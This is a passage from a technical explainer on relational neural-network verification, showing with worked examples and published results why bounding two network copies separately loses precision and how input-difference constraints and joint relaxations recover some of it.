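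Published comparisons usually report the two losses together. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) compares a small network with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the two networks separately and subtracting the bounds puts the output difference in [−21.83, 21.12]. Bounding the difference from the first layer onwards gives roughly [−3.11, 2.56], an interval less than one-seventh as wide. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) uses subtraction of separate output intervals as a baseline on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, for aircraft collision avoidance and digit recognition. Its own analysis, which follows the difference through the layers, proved many more of the properties. Both papers concern differential verification, so their results correspond to ε = 0 with slightly different weights.

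### Large regions and small ones

The precision lost by bounding the copies separately depends mainly on how large the region Ω is compared with ε. Let R be the longest side of Ω, and let N be R/ε rounded up to a whole number. For global robustness with ε > 0, the second factor in the formula above is at most N.

To see why, take a point where f is smallest and a point where it is largest, and draw a straight line between them. The line stays inside the box. Cut it into N equal steps. Within one step no coordinate changes by more than R/N, which is at most ε, so the two ends of each step form a permitted pair. Over all N steps, f climbs by max f − min f in total, so at least one step must climb by at least 1/N of that. Hence

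Δ(ε) ≥ (max f − min f) / N.

For g, R is 2 and ε is 0.1, so N is 20. The loss reaches this maximum because g increases at the same rate everywhere. The step network s has the same N, but its entire increase occurs within a single step of length 0.1, so bounding the copies separately loses no precision. Separate bounds therefore lose the most precision for networks that change gradually across the region. A small δ does hold for those networks, and a proof of it would be most useful there.

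Global properties combine a large region with a small permitted difference between inputs. If an image classifier takes pixel values between 0 and 1, and ε is 1/255, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image, then N is 255. Individual fairness can be worse. When two applicants may differ only in gender, the tolerance on every other feature is zero, and the straight-line argument no longer limits the loss. If the score does not depend on gender, the true difference is exactly 0, but the difference computed from separate bounds is still at least the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Ω, which may be large because of income or credit history.

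Ignoring the closeness constraint loses less precision when the input region is small. If both inputs lie in a box whose sides are no longer than ε, every pair in the box satisfies the constraint, so ignoring it loses no precision. For example, if g's inputs lie in [0.4, 0.5] and ε = 0.1, then ReLU(x) lies in [0.4, 0.5] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so interval propagation bounds the difference by [0.4, 0.5] − [0.4, 0.5] = [−0.1, 0.1], which is exact. If both inputs lie within ε of a reference photo, the sides of the box are at most 2ε long, and bounding the copies separately at most doubles the width of the result.

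This loss does not occur when one of the two inputs is fixed at a reference point c. The output f(c) is then a known number, so the output difference lies in [L − f(c), U − f(c)], which is exact whenever [L, U] is. This may be one reason why tools developed for local robustness could work without linking two copies of the network.

Shrinking the input region narrows the bounds within a copy, but does not make them tighter relative to the exact range. Stolfi and de Figueiredo evaluate x(10 − x) for x in [3, 5] and get [15, 35], five times as wide as the exact range [21, 25]. For x in [3.9, 4.1] they get [23.01, 25.01], still five times as wide as the exact range [23.79, 24.19]. But the computed width has fallen from 20 to 2, and for a property with a fixed limit δ, the absolute width decides whether the proof succeeds.

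## Why do linear bounds also lose the link between the copies?

Interval propagation reduces every neuron to two numbers, so the output bounds don't record how the output depends on the input. Linear bound propagation writes the bounds as linear functions of the input. When ε = 0, both copies have the same input x, so the terms in x can cancel when the verifier subtracts one copy's bound from the other's. This is the most favourable case, and the true output difference is always 0, but the computed bound is usually well above 0.

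### Stable neurons cancel exactly

If every neuron is stable over the region, f is a single linear formula Ax + b there. The upper and lower bounds coincide with it, and the output difference is

(Ax + b) − (Ax + b) = 0.

For g on [0.4, 0.5], where both neurons are stable, the difference is x − x = 0, while interval subtraction gave [−0.1, 0.1].

Formulas also give the exact range for the earlier comparison of 2.1x with 2x on [−1, 1], where intervals gave [−4.1, 4.1]. Paulsen and colleagues show that subtracting the formulas leaves 0.1x, whose range is [−0.1, 0.1]. They then apply a ReLU to each function. Both ReLUs are unstable, and if the verifier replaces each with its constant limits, the bound on the difference becomes [0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1], while the true range is [0, 0.1].

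Constant limits are the crudest way to treat an unstable neuron. The triangles described in the first section give [−1, 1.05] here, which is about half as wide but still far from the true range.

### One unstable neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron has the same input x in both copies, where x ranges over [l, u] and l < 0 < u. Its outputs in the two copies, h and h′, are then equal. But the verifier relaxes each copy separately. It requires both (x, h) and (x, h′) to lie in the triangle around the ReLU graph, with no constraint that contains both h and h′.

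At x = 0 the triangle extends from height 0 up to the relaxation gap,

G = −lu/(u − l).

The relaxation therefore allows h = G, on the upper line, together with h′ = 0, on the true function. Each value is allowed for its own copy, but their difference is G when the true difference is 0. Swapping the copies gives −G. On [−1, 1], these false differences are 0.5 and −0.5.

Any linear upper and lower bounds on the ReLU are at least G apart at x = 0, whatever slopes the verifier chooses. The upper bound has to be at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u, so it is at least G at x = 0. The lower bound is at most 0 there, because the ReLU itself is 0.

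G depends on how evenly the range straddles zero. It is always smaller than both u and −l, so a neuron that is barely unstable adds little imprecision. For example, G is only about 0.099 for the range [−0.1, 10].

The network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two unstable neurons, each with a gap of 0.5 on [−1, 1]. At x = 0, the relaxation allows the first copy to have neuron values 0.5 and 0, which gives g = 0.5, and the second copy to have 0 and 0.5, which gives g = −0.5. The two errors add up to an output difference of 1.0, although the true difference is 0. Intervals gave 2 for this network, so the linear bounds halve the error.

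### How later weights scale and add the gaps

For a network with one hidden layer, let wⱼ be the output weight of neuron j and Gⱼ its gap, with Gⱼ = 0 for stable neurons. If wⱼ is positive, the output difference is largest when the first copy is on the upper line and the second on the true function. If wⱼ is negative, the roles are reversed. In both cases neuron j contributes at most |wⱼ|Gⱼ, so the false difference is at most

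Σⱼ |wⱼ| Gⱼ.

The signs of the weights do not help, because errors in the two copies can point in opposite directions. The sum is reached when one input puts all the unstable neurons at zero, as x = 0 does for g. Otherwise, a linear program gives a somewhat smaller number because it has to use the same x throughout.

The following table gives bounds on the output difference for the three small networks from the previous section at ε = 0, where the true difference is always 0.

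| Network on [−1, 1] | Subtracting intervals | Subtracting exact ranges | Linear program with separate triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) | [−3, 3] | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| g(x) | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| s(x) = ReLU(20x) − ReLU(20x − 2) | [−38, 38] | [−2, 2] | [−19, 19] |

The step network s shows how loose linear bounds can be when weights are large. Its neurons have gaps of 10 and 9.9 and switch at x = 0 and x = 0.1, so the linear program bounds the output difference by 19 instead of the full 19.9. The exact output ranges give a much better bound of 2 without any link between the copies. Linear bounds can therefore be worse than separate analysis if the separate analysis is precise enough.

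In deeper networks, the false difference from one layer enters the next. Suppose the inputs of an unstable neuron already differ falsely by E. If the verifier encloses the neuron between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l), its outputs can differ by up to

λE + G.

Since λ is below 1, the neuron shrinks the old error, but it also adds its own gap. The next layer's weights then multiply and add these differences again.

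Adding another ReLU after g gives a small example. Since g(x) = x, ReLU(g(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x). The formula allows a false difference of ½ × 1 + ½ = 1 between the copies, and a linear program reduces it to 5/6. This difference occurs at x = 1/3, where the relaxation allows g = 2/3 and an output of 5/6 in the first copy, but g = 0 and an output of 0 in the second. Each copy's output lies in [0, 1], so a bound of 5/6 is nearly vacuous. Computing the same function with one ReLU instead of three would give a bound of 1/2.

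### Slopes and intercepts

For a whole network, linear bound propagation ends with two formulas for each output,

f(x) ≤ A_U x + b_U and f(x′) ≥ A_L x′ + b_L,

where A_U and A_L are rows of slopes and b_U and b_L are intercepts. Subtracting them gives

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ A_U x − A_L x′ + b_U − b_L.

If x = x′, the right-hand side becomes (A_U − A_L)x + (b_U − b_L). The two formulas enclose the graph of f in a band, and the bound on the output difference is the band's greatest vertical thickness. The loss has two parts.

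The slope loss arises where A_U and A_L differ, because the terms in x then don't fully cancel. For a box centred on zero with half-width rᵢ in coordinate i, this loss is the sum over i of |A_U,ᵢ − A_L,ᵢ| rᵢ. The intercept loss is b_U − b_L, which remains even when the slopes agree. The same split works for a box centred elsewhere if we measure the intercepts at its centre.

For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], the upper line is x/2 + 1/2 and the lower line is αx. If α = 1/2, the lines are parallel and the entire loss of 1/2 comes from the intercept. If α = 0 or α = 1, the difference in slopes adds another 1/2, which doubles the bound to 1.

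DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*) sets the lower slope α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. This rule is sensible for one copy, but it bounds the difference between two copies of a single neuron by the smaller of u and −l, which is up to twice the gap G. A verifier that tunes α can reduce this bound to G.

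Slope losses from different neurons can also cancel. For g, let α be the lower slope for ReLU(−x) in the first copy and α′ the lower slope for ReLU(x) in the second. The upper bound on the output difference is (α − α′)x + 1. If both slopes are 0, or both are 1, the x term vanishes and the bound is 1, which matches the linear program's. If they differ by 1, the bound is 2 and the link between the copies is lost entirely.

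Paulsen and Wang print the formulas for their example of rounded weights, so the two losses can be read off. With x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2, the upper bound on the rounded network's output f̃ minus the original output f is

1.68x₁ − 1.63x₂ + 14.5.

In the upper bound, the intercepts contribute 14.5 and the slopes at most 2 × (1.68 + 1.63) = 6.6, which gives the 21.12 quoted earlier. In the lower bound, the intercepts contribute 14.7 and the slopes 7.1. So about two thirds of the width comes from the intercepts and would remain even if the slopes matched perfectly. A small part of the slope difference is real, since the two networks have different weights.

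The intercepts begin to build up at the first neuron, which computes ReLU(1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂). Its input ranges over [−7.6, 7.6], and its gap is 3.8. Its upper line is 0.95x₁ − 0.95x₂ + 3.8, but the neuron and its rounded counterpart never differ by more than 0.4.

### Zonotopes and their error terms

Zonotopes seem better suited because they always use parallel lines. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared error terms that each range from −1 to 1. Weighted sums are exact in this form, and subtracting one quantity from another can cancel the error terms they share.

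The verifier DeepZ works this way. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows its enclosure of an unstable ReLU as a parallelogram whose two sloping sides have slope u/(u − l). On [−1, 1] the enclosure is

ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4,

where e is a new error term that stands for the unknown position between the two lines. In the composed network the other copy gets a new error term of its own, e′. Subtraction gives

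(x/2 + 1/4 + e/4) − (x/2 + 1/4 + e′/4) = (e − e′)/4,

which ranges over [−0.5, 0.5]. The terms in x cancel completely, so there is no slope loss, but e and e′ vary independently and the false difference is again the full gap. For g the four error terms add up to the same 1.0 as before.

If the inputs are identical, using one error term for both copies would restore the link between them. ReLU(x) deviates from the line by the same amount in both, so e = e′ and the difference is 0. Sharing the term would be unsound if the inputs could differ, because the deviations could then differ too.

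Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, make the same point about differential zonotopes, which describe each run and the difference between runs. All these zonotopes have to share their error terms. Otherwise, the bound on the difference would be no tighter than the one from subtracting the two runs' zonotopes.

The size of the new error term also matters. In a worked example, Athavale and colleagues enclose a ReLU with input range [−1, 1] and set both the new term's coefficient and the constant to 0.5. This is sound, but 0.25 is enough for both. Using 0.25 would shrink their network's output bound from [0, 3] to [0, 2.5], against a true range of [0, 2]. In a composed network, using 0.5 instead of 0.25 would double the neuron's false difference from 0.5 to 1.

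Narrower neuron ranges help too. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* computes refined bounds l and u for a neuron and builds a smaller parallelogram from them. For instance, narrowing [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 1] would reduce the gap from 1/2 to 1/3. But a sound range has to include every value the neuron takes, so a substantial gap remains if the neuron's input can be clearly positive for some x and clearly negative for others.

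### Separate and joint convex hulls

Linear bounds lose the link between the copies because they relax the neurons separately. Linear constraints can express the link, since the equation h = h′ is itself linear. A polyhedron, which is a region described by linear inequalities, can therefore include it.

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it. For two copies of a neuron with the same input, the possible values are the points

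(x, h, h′) = (x, ReLU(x), ReLU(x)).

All of these points lie in the plane h = h′, so their convex hull does too. A verifier that used this joint hull would get a difference of exactly 0 between h and h′. The next layer's inputs would then be equal in the two copies, so the same argument would apply to every later layer, and the output difference would be 0.

Plain self-composition builds one hull for (x, h) and another for (x, h′), and requires each point to lie in both. The intersection of these two regions is larger than the joint hull. On [−1, 1], it contains the point (x, h, h′) = (0, ½, 0), because (0, ½) is halfway between the first copy's true points at x = −1 and x = 1, and (0, 0) is on the second copy's graph. The joint hull excludes this point because all true joint points have h = h′, so any convex combination of them does too. The hull of an intersection always lies inside the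 intersection of the hulls, and it can be much smaller.

The joint hull is also informative when the two inputs differ. ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so h − h′ lies between 0 and x − x′. Fukuda and colleagues draw this region as two triangles that meet at the origin.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the effect on the small network described earlier, where an attacker has to shift the inputs (14, 11) and (11, 14) by the same amount. For each input, take the margin by which the correct class wins. The property holds if the larger margin is never negative. The methods they compared differ in where they link the two copies:

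| Where the copies are linked | Computed lower bound |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | −13.25 and −31.44 for the two margins |
| At the inputs, with linear bounds from input to output | −5.306 for the larger margin |
| At the inputs, with a separate triangle for every ReLU | −1.564 for the larger margin |
| At the inputs and through joint constraints on each pair of ReLUs | 0 for the larger margin |

Only the method in the last row proves the property. The third row is the most informative about self-composition because its linear program fails even with the exact relation between the inputs and the best separate enclosure of each neuron. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this failure to computing the enclosures in isolation. The results come from a single hand-made network with two ReLUs per copy, so they are little guide to the size of the effect in other networks.

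Banerjee and colleagues note that unrestricted polyhedra, which could describe all the neurons of both copies at once, are more precise but do not scale to large networks. The usual algorithms work with both the faces and the corners of a polyhedron, and either list can be exponentially longer than the other. Even a box in d dimensions has 2d faces and 2^d corners. A box over the 600 ReLUs of the composed collision-avoidance network mentioned earlier would have far too many corners to list.

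Approximate joint hulls take less computation than exact ones. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2022) uses them for ordinary single-run properties and reports precise verification of a realistic autonomous-driving network within a few minutes. Such methods bound groups of neurons together, and in a composed network a group could consist of a neuron and its counterpart in the other copy. That would help only if the constraints on the two neurons' inputs already forced those inputs to be equal or close, since otherwise the joint hull would have no link to preserve.

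### A network with two hidden layers

In the weight-rounding example from the second section, f and f̃ each have two hidden layers of two neurons. Both receive the same input, with x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]. Paulsen and colleagues report three bounds on the output difference:

| Method | Bound | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the two output ranges | [−25.76, 22.93] | 48.69 |
| Subtracting linear formulas on the merged network | [−21.36, 19.13] | 40.49 |
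| Difference tracking | [−0.53, 6.81] | 7.34 |

The last bound is for f̃ − f and the other two are for f − f̃, but the order of subtraction does not affect the widths. Using formulas instead of numbers narrows the interval by only 17 percent.

The printed formulas explain why. For f the verifier ReluVal computes

−1.2x₁ − 1.1x₂ ≤ f ≤ −1.1x₁ − x₂ + 19.53,

and for f̃ it computes

−x₁ − x₂ ≤ f̃ ≤ −x₁ − x₂ + 20.

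Subtracting the lower formula for f̃ from the upper formula for f leaves −0.1x₁ + 19.53. The terms in x nearly cancel because the two networks are so similar, so the bound comes almost entirely from the intercept. Its maximum, at x₁ = 4, is the 19.13 in the table. The published figures are not fully consistent, since these formulas give a lower bound of −21.7 instead of the printed −21.36, and subtracting the ranges they imply gives about [−27.7, 25.1]. The discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

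The large constants apparently come from a single pair of neurons in the first hidden layer, ReLU(1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂) in f and ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) in f̃. Their inputs range over [−2.9, 9.3] and [−2, 10], so both are unstable, and ReluVal replaces their outputs with the constant limits [0, 9.3] and [0, 10]. The intercepts 19.53 and 20 are exactly 2.1 × 9.3 and 2 × 10, which would follow if the next layer multiplies this neuron's output by 2.1 in f and by the rounded weight 2 in f̃. But the inputs of the two neurons never differ by more than 1.1, and difference tracking uses this to bound the difference between their outputs by [0, 1.1].

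This example overstates the weakness of linear bounds because it uses constant limits, which allow heights of 9.3 and 10 around these neurons. A triangle would leave gaps of only about 2.2 and 1.7. Better relaxations still don't remove the problem. DeepPoly, which uses sloping lines, failed to verify that two identical networks agree when Paulsen and colleagues tested it.

### Smooth activations

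Some networks use the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) instead of ReLU. Its S-shaped graph is not straight on any interval, so a sigmoid neuron has no stable state in which a linear function describes it exactly. Every sigmoid neuron therefore leaves a gap in each copy unless its input is constant, even when the region is small.

The gap shrinks quickly as the input range narrows. Two parallel lines with the slope of the chord between the curve's endpoints are about 0.28 apart on [−4, 4] and about 0.014 apart on [−1, 1]. The gap can never reach 1, whereas a ReLU's gap grows without limit. But in both cases, the relaxation allows one copy to be at the top of its band while the other is at the bottom, and the errors add up through the later weights.

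*DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and feeds its hidden values back in at the next step. The network has two sigmoid neurons and reads two inputs. The paper rounds the network's weights to whole numbers and bounds the difference between the original and rounded versions' outputs. Running POPQORN, a verifier that uses linear bounds, on the combined network gives [−1.91, 1.93]. Bounding the difference at every step gives [−0.34, 0.54], less than a quarter as wide.

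Because the weights differ, the true difference in this example is not 0, and the first interval could be wide because the networks really disagree. Mohammadinejad and colleagues ruled out that explanation in a separate test by subtracting a network from an identical copy of itself. The difference is always 0, but POPQORN could not prove any bound below 2.0.

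## How much precision does a constraint on the input difference recover?

Relational properties mostly concern inputs that are close but not equal. The condition |x − x′| ≤ ε rules out most pairs of inputs, so a verifier that can use it should get better bounds. For the example network g with ε = 0.1, adding the condition to a linear program lowers the bound on the output difference from 2 to 1.05. The true value is 0.1, and no smaller ε brings the bound below 1.

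### A thin band inside a square

For a network with one input, each pair (x, x′) is a point in the plane. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], the pairs fill a square with sides of length 2. The pairs with |x − x′| ≤ 0.1 form a band around the diagonal x = x′, and the rest of the square is two right-angled triangles whose short sides are 1.9 long. The triangles have a total area of 1.9² = 3.61, so the band has an area of 4 − 3.61 = 0.39, which is 9.75% of the square.

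Each additional input multiplies this share by 0.0975, because the constraint applies to each coordinate separately. With five inputs, the permitted pairs make up about 0.0009% of the box. The band runs from corner to corner, so a verifier that accepts only boxes must analyze the whole box, which has over 100,000 times the volume of the permitted pairs.

The precision lost by ignoring the constraint depends on more than volume. The earlier comparison of the three small networks showed that the step network s loses none when the output ranges are exact.

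### Three ways to state the constraint

One option is to change the coordinates so that the composed network takes x and a shift d as inputs, with d between −ε and ε, and computes x′ = x + d in its first layer. The new input region is a box, so any verifier accepts it. The box includes some points where x′ is outside the input range, such as x = 1 and d = 0.1, which give x′ = 1.1. For g, the box has area 0.4, while the exact region has area 0.39. A proof over the larger area is still valid, but a counterexample might use an x′ that is not a legal input.

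A box can express the input constraints of some properties exactly. If an attacker adds the same shift to several fixed inputs, the composed network can take the shift as its only input and add it to each fixed input. If two loan applicants may differ only in gender, both copies can share the input neurons for all other features.

Boetius and Leue generalize the substitution by placing a hand-built auxiliary network in front of the copies. This network maps a box onto exactly the set of permitted pairs. For global robustness, it computes x′ by adding d to x and moving any coordinate that has left the input range back to the nearest limit. Moving a coordinate back never takes x′ further from x, because x lies within the range. For monotonicity, the auxiliary network receives two values of the chosen feature and passes the smaller to one copy and the larger to the other.

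The auxiliary network generates exactly the right pairs, but a verifier may still relax it. Moving values back into range requires a minimum and a maximum, which adds two ReLUs per input. In the example with ε = 0.1, the ReLU that enforces the lower limit takes inputs in [−0.1, 2.1]. At x = −1 and d = 0.1, the upper line of its relaxation allows x′ to be as high as −0.81, so the relaxed inputs can differ by 0.19 instead of 0.1.

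A linear program can use the constraint directly, because −ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε is a pair of linear inequalities for each coordinate. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) formulate global robustness as the problem of maximizing |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs in Ω with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε. Replacing each ReLU with its triangle relaxation gives a linear program whose optimal value is an upper bound on the true maximum.

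Linear bound propagation can use the constraint without a solver. For each coordinate, the permitted pairs form a hexagon, which is the square with two of its corners cut off. A linear function reaches its maximum over a hexagon at one of the six corners, so the verifier can check the corners for each coordinate and add up the maxima.

None of these encodings makes interval propagation more precise. As an earlier section showed, the substitution widens the interval bound for g from ±2 to ±2.1, and moving x′ back into range only restores the bound to ±2.

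Linear formulas, unlike intervals, keep a record of how x′ depends on x. Suppose the bound on the output difference contains the terms ax − a′x′. Substituting x′ = x + d turns them into (a − a′)x − a′d. If x lies between −r and r, this is at most

|a − a′|r + |a′|ε.

The first term is the slope loss from the previous section, and the second is proportional to ε. But the intercepts are the same as before.

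### One ReLU with the constraint

Consider a ReLU neuron with input x in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, and its counterpart with input x′ in the same range. Let h and h′ be their outputs, and suppose 0 ≤ ε ≤ u. The linear program looks for the largest possible h − h′. The triangle around the first neuron limits h to at most u(x − l)/(u − l). The triangle around the second requires h′ to be at least 0 and at least x′, and x′ is at least x − ε. Therefore

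h − h′ ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) − max(0, x − ε).

Up to x = ε, the right-hand side grows, because the subtracted term is 0. Beyond that point the subtracted term grows at rate 1, which is faster than the other term, whose slope u/(u − l) is below 1. The maximum is therefore at x = ε:

h − h′ ≤ u(ε − l)/(u − l).

The linear program reaches this value with x = ε, x′ = 0 and h′ = 0, so only a tighter relaxation can improve the bound.

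On [−1, 1] with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.55, while the true maximum is 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.01 only lowers the bound to 0.505. At ε = 0 the bound is still 0.5, which is the relaxation gap.

Without the constraint, the bound would be u, which exceeds the true maximum ε by u − ε. With the constraint, the excess is

u(ε − l)/(u − l) − ε = (u − ε) · (−l)/(u − l).

The constraint thus removes a fraction u/(u − l) of the excess, whatever the value of ε. This fraction is 50% for the range [−1, 1] and 99% for [−0.1, 10].

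For g, the linear program gives a bound of 1 + ε/2, or 1.05 at ε = 0.1. The inputs x = 0.05 and x′ = −0.05, for example, reach this bound. The relaxation allows ReLU(x) = 0.525 and ReLU(−x) = 0 in the first copy, and ReLU(x′) = 0 and ReLU(−x′) = 0.525 in the second. The outputs are then 0.525 and −0.525, although the true outputs are 0.05 and −0.05.

The table gives the bounds for all three example networks on [−1, 1] with ε = 0.1. Each number is an upper bound on the absolute value of the difference.

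| Network | Linear program without the constraint | With the constraint | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| g(x) | 2 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| s(x) = ReLU(20x) − ReLU(20x − 2) | 20 | 20 | 2 |

The constraint recovers no precision for s, because the largest relaxed difference occurs at x = 0.1 and x′ = 0, a pair the constraint permits.

Linear bound propagation can match these numbers only if it uses suitable slopes. For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], a lower line of slope 1/2 gives 0.55, but slope 0 gives 1, the same as with no constraint. For g, slope 0 is best. If both lower lines in the upper bound have slope α, the result is 1 + (½ + α)ε, which is 1.05 for α = 0 and 1.15 for α = 1. Substituting x′ = x + d also loses a little precision, because the neuron ranges in the second copy become [−1.1, 1.1]. The best bound for g is then 1.1, unless the verifier also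 receives the limits on x′.

### When the constraint recovers everything, and when a floor remains

If every neuron is stable over Ω, then f(x) = Ax + b for some row of slopes A, and f(x) − f(x′) = A(x − x′). With the constraint, the bound is

ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|),

which is exact as long as every side of Ω is at least ε long. In this case the constraint recovers all the precision that bounding the copies separately loses.

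When a network has unstable neurons, the bound on the output difference usually stays above zero however small ε is, because the constraint relates the inputs of the two copies but not the relaxed outputs of their neurons. A pair of equal inputs satisfies the constraint for every ε, so the linear program for any positive ε includes all the cases it allows at ε = 0. Its bound therefore can't be smaller than the bound at ε = 0, which is 1 for g.

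This floor rules out some very simple proofs of monotonicity. A single ReLU never decreases, so h can't exceed h′ when x ≤ x′. But on [−1, 1], a linear program with the constraint x ≤ x′ still allows h = 0.5 and h′ = 0 at x = x′ = 0. A proof needs an upper bound of 0 on h − h′, and the linear program returns 0.5.

The floor is independent of ε because the neuron ranges [l, u] depend on Ω. In local robustness, by contrast, ε sets the size of the region itself, so a smaller ε also narrows the neuron ranges and makes more neurons stable. In their paper on twin networks, Wang and colleagues compare the two situations for

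f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)).

With ε = 0.1 and the reference input fixed at (0, 0), the inputs of the two hidden neurons lie in [−0.15, 0.15]. A linear program bounds the output to [0, 0.144], close to the exact range of [0, 0.125]. For global robustness over [−1, 1]², the hidden neurons' inputs range over [−1.5, 1.5]. The exact output difference lies in [−0.2, 0.2], but the reported bound is [−2.85, 1.5] when the linear program links the copies only at their inputs.

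That interval is wider than necessary. The paper calculates that each copy's output lies in [0, 1.44], so the difference must lie in [−1.44, 1.44] even without the constraint. The best bounds are also symmetric about zero, because swapping the copies only flips the sign of the difference. Solving the linear program by hand with the stated neuron ranges gives ±1.34, which is 6.7 times too wide rather than the reported 10.9.

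Even with the corrected figure, the gain is much smaller than for g. The constraint lowers the bound only from 1.44 to 1.34, which removes about 8% of the excess. The worst case has x = (0.7, 0.35) and x′ = (0.6, 0.35). The first copy's true output is 0.875, but two upper lines in succession raise it to 1.34. The second copy's true output is 0.725, but the relaxation raises the hidden neuron with the negative weight from 0.05 to 0.775, which lowers the output to 0. Errors from separate layers add up within each copy, and the input constraint limits none of them. Wang and colleagues obtain [−0.275, 0.275] when they also constrain the differences at the hidden layer.

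### Two inputs and one shared perturbation

Banerjee and colleagues built a verifier called RaVeN and illustrate it with the small network from the second section. That network computes h₁ = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−2i₁ + i₂), and its class scores are h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁. In the example, an attacker adds the same shift (d₁, d₂) to the inputs (14, 11) and (11, 14), with each coordinate of the shift between −6 and 6.

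Let h₁′ and h₂′ be the hidden values for the second input. The correct class leads by a margin of m₁ = 2(h₁ − h₂) for the first input and m₂ = 2(h₂′ − h₁′) for the second. A proof needs a lower bound of at least 0 on the larger margin. Here the input constraint is stricter than a band because the two shifted inputs always differ by exactly (3, −3).

The steps behind the four methods' bounds in the previous section show where each method loses precision. Running the zonotope verifier DeepZ on each copy gives the separate bounds, −13.25 for m₁ and −31.44 for m₂. The true minimum margins are −2 and −18, so even an exact verifier couldn't prove the property by treating the inputs separately.

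The next method keeps the linear formulas that DeepZ produces for the margins instead of only their minimum values. Banerjee and colleagues call it the input-output formulation and credit it to Zeng, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. Carrying out the DeepZ steps for this network gives

m₁ ≥ 2.75 + 1.36d₁ − 1.31d₂,

m₂ ≥ −13.44 − 1.86d₁ + 1.31d₂.

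Both formulas contain the same shift, and their slopes have opposite signs, so a shift that lowers one margin's bound tends to raise the other's. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. With weights of 0.578 and 0.422, d₁ cancels:

0.578m₁ + 0.422m₂ ≥ −4.09 − 0.203d₂ ≥ −5.31.

This matches the published −5.306. But the formula for m₂, taken alone, has a minimum of −32.44, so the published −31.44 is probably a misprint.

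Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, derive the weighted average for any number of runs. Let aᵢ be the value of run i's formula when the shift is zero, let Lᵢⱼ be its slope in coordinate j, and let the weights pᵢ be non-negative and add up to 1. The lower bound on the largest margin is then

Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ pᵢLᵢⱼ|.

Opposing slopes cancel inside the absolute value. With the best weights, this is the strongest result that the given formulas can prove.

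The input-output formulation reduces each copy to a single formula before linking the copies. RaVeN instead keeps every neuron as a variable in one optimization problem, relaxes each ReLU to a triangle, and applies the same shift to both copies. This raises the bound to −1.564. The worst case is now a shift of about (−6, −1.84), for which the true margins are 0 and 4.3. At this shift, the relaxation allows h₂ = 0.78 and h₁′ = 2.94, when both are actually 0. These errors lower both margins to −1.564.

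The false values h₁ = 0 and h₁′ = 2.94 can't occur together. For every shift, the input of h₁ is exactly 6 higher than the input of h₁′, and the input of h₂ is exactly 9 lower than that of h₂′. ReLU never reverses an order, so h₁ ≥ h₁′ and h₂ ≤ h₂′. Adding the margins gives

m₁ + m₂ = 2(h₁ − h₁′) + 2(h₂′ − h₂) ≥ 0,

so they can't both be negative. When RaVeN adds constraints on the hidden-layer differences, its bound rises to 0 and the proof succeeds. No method could prove a higher bound, because the shift (0, 6) makes all four hidden values 0 and both margins 0. Banerjee and colleagues count such a tie as a correct classification.

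### Results on trained networks

In experiments on larger networks, linking only the inputs also gained little precision. Banerjee and colleagues took batches of five photographs from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images, and computed how many in each batch a network must still classify correctly under any shared perturbation. They write that the input-output formulation "hardly outperforms" verifying each image separately. In another test, a network with tanh activations read strings of 20 handwritten binary digits. At ε = 0.3, one baseline bounded the number of misread digits by 20, which is vacuous for a string of that length, and the other bounded it by 19.85. RaVeN's bound was 15.

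On one CIFAR10 network with ε = 8/255, RaVeN's layer-by-layer constraints guaranteed an accuracy of 15% without hidden-layer differences and 37% with them. MNBaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that analyzed every image separately, reached 25%. So on this network, handling the ReLUs more precisely helped more than linking the inputs did. However, the images in a batch are unrelated, so their hidden values may differ greatly, and the percentages may not carry over to pairs of nearly identical inputs.

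Tuning the slopes for both runs jointly recovers more precision from the link between their inputs than tuning them separately. Banerjee and Singh compared the two approaches on pairs of images with four networks, two trained on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR10. On one digit network, tuning the slopes separately gave a bound of −0.2, and linking the inputs afterwards raised it only to −0.05. The bound also stayed negative on the other three networks. Joint tuning proved the property on all four.

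Even with joint tuning, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the layer-by-layer linear program for the same neuron ranges, for the reason given in the first section. The linear program gives 1.05 for g and −1.564 for the two shifted inputs.

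## Can splitting the problem into cases make the plain composition precise?

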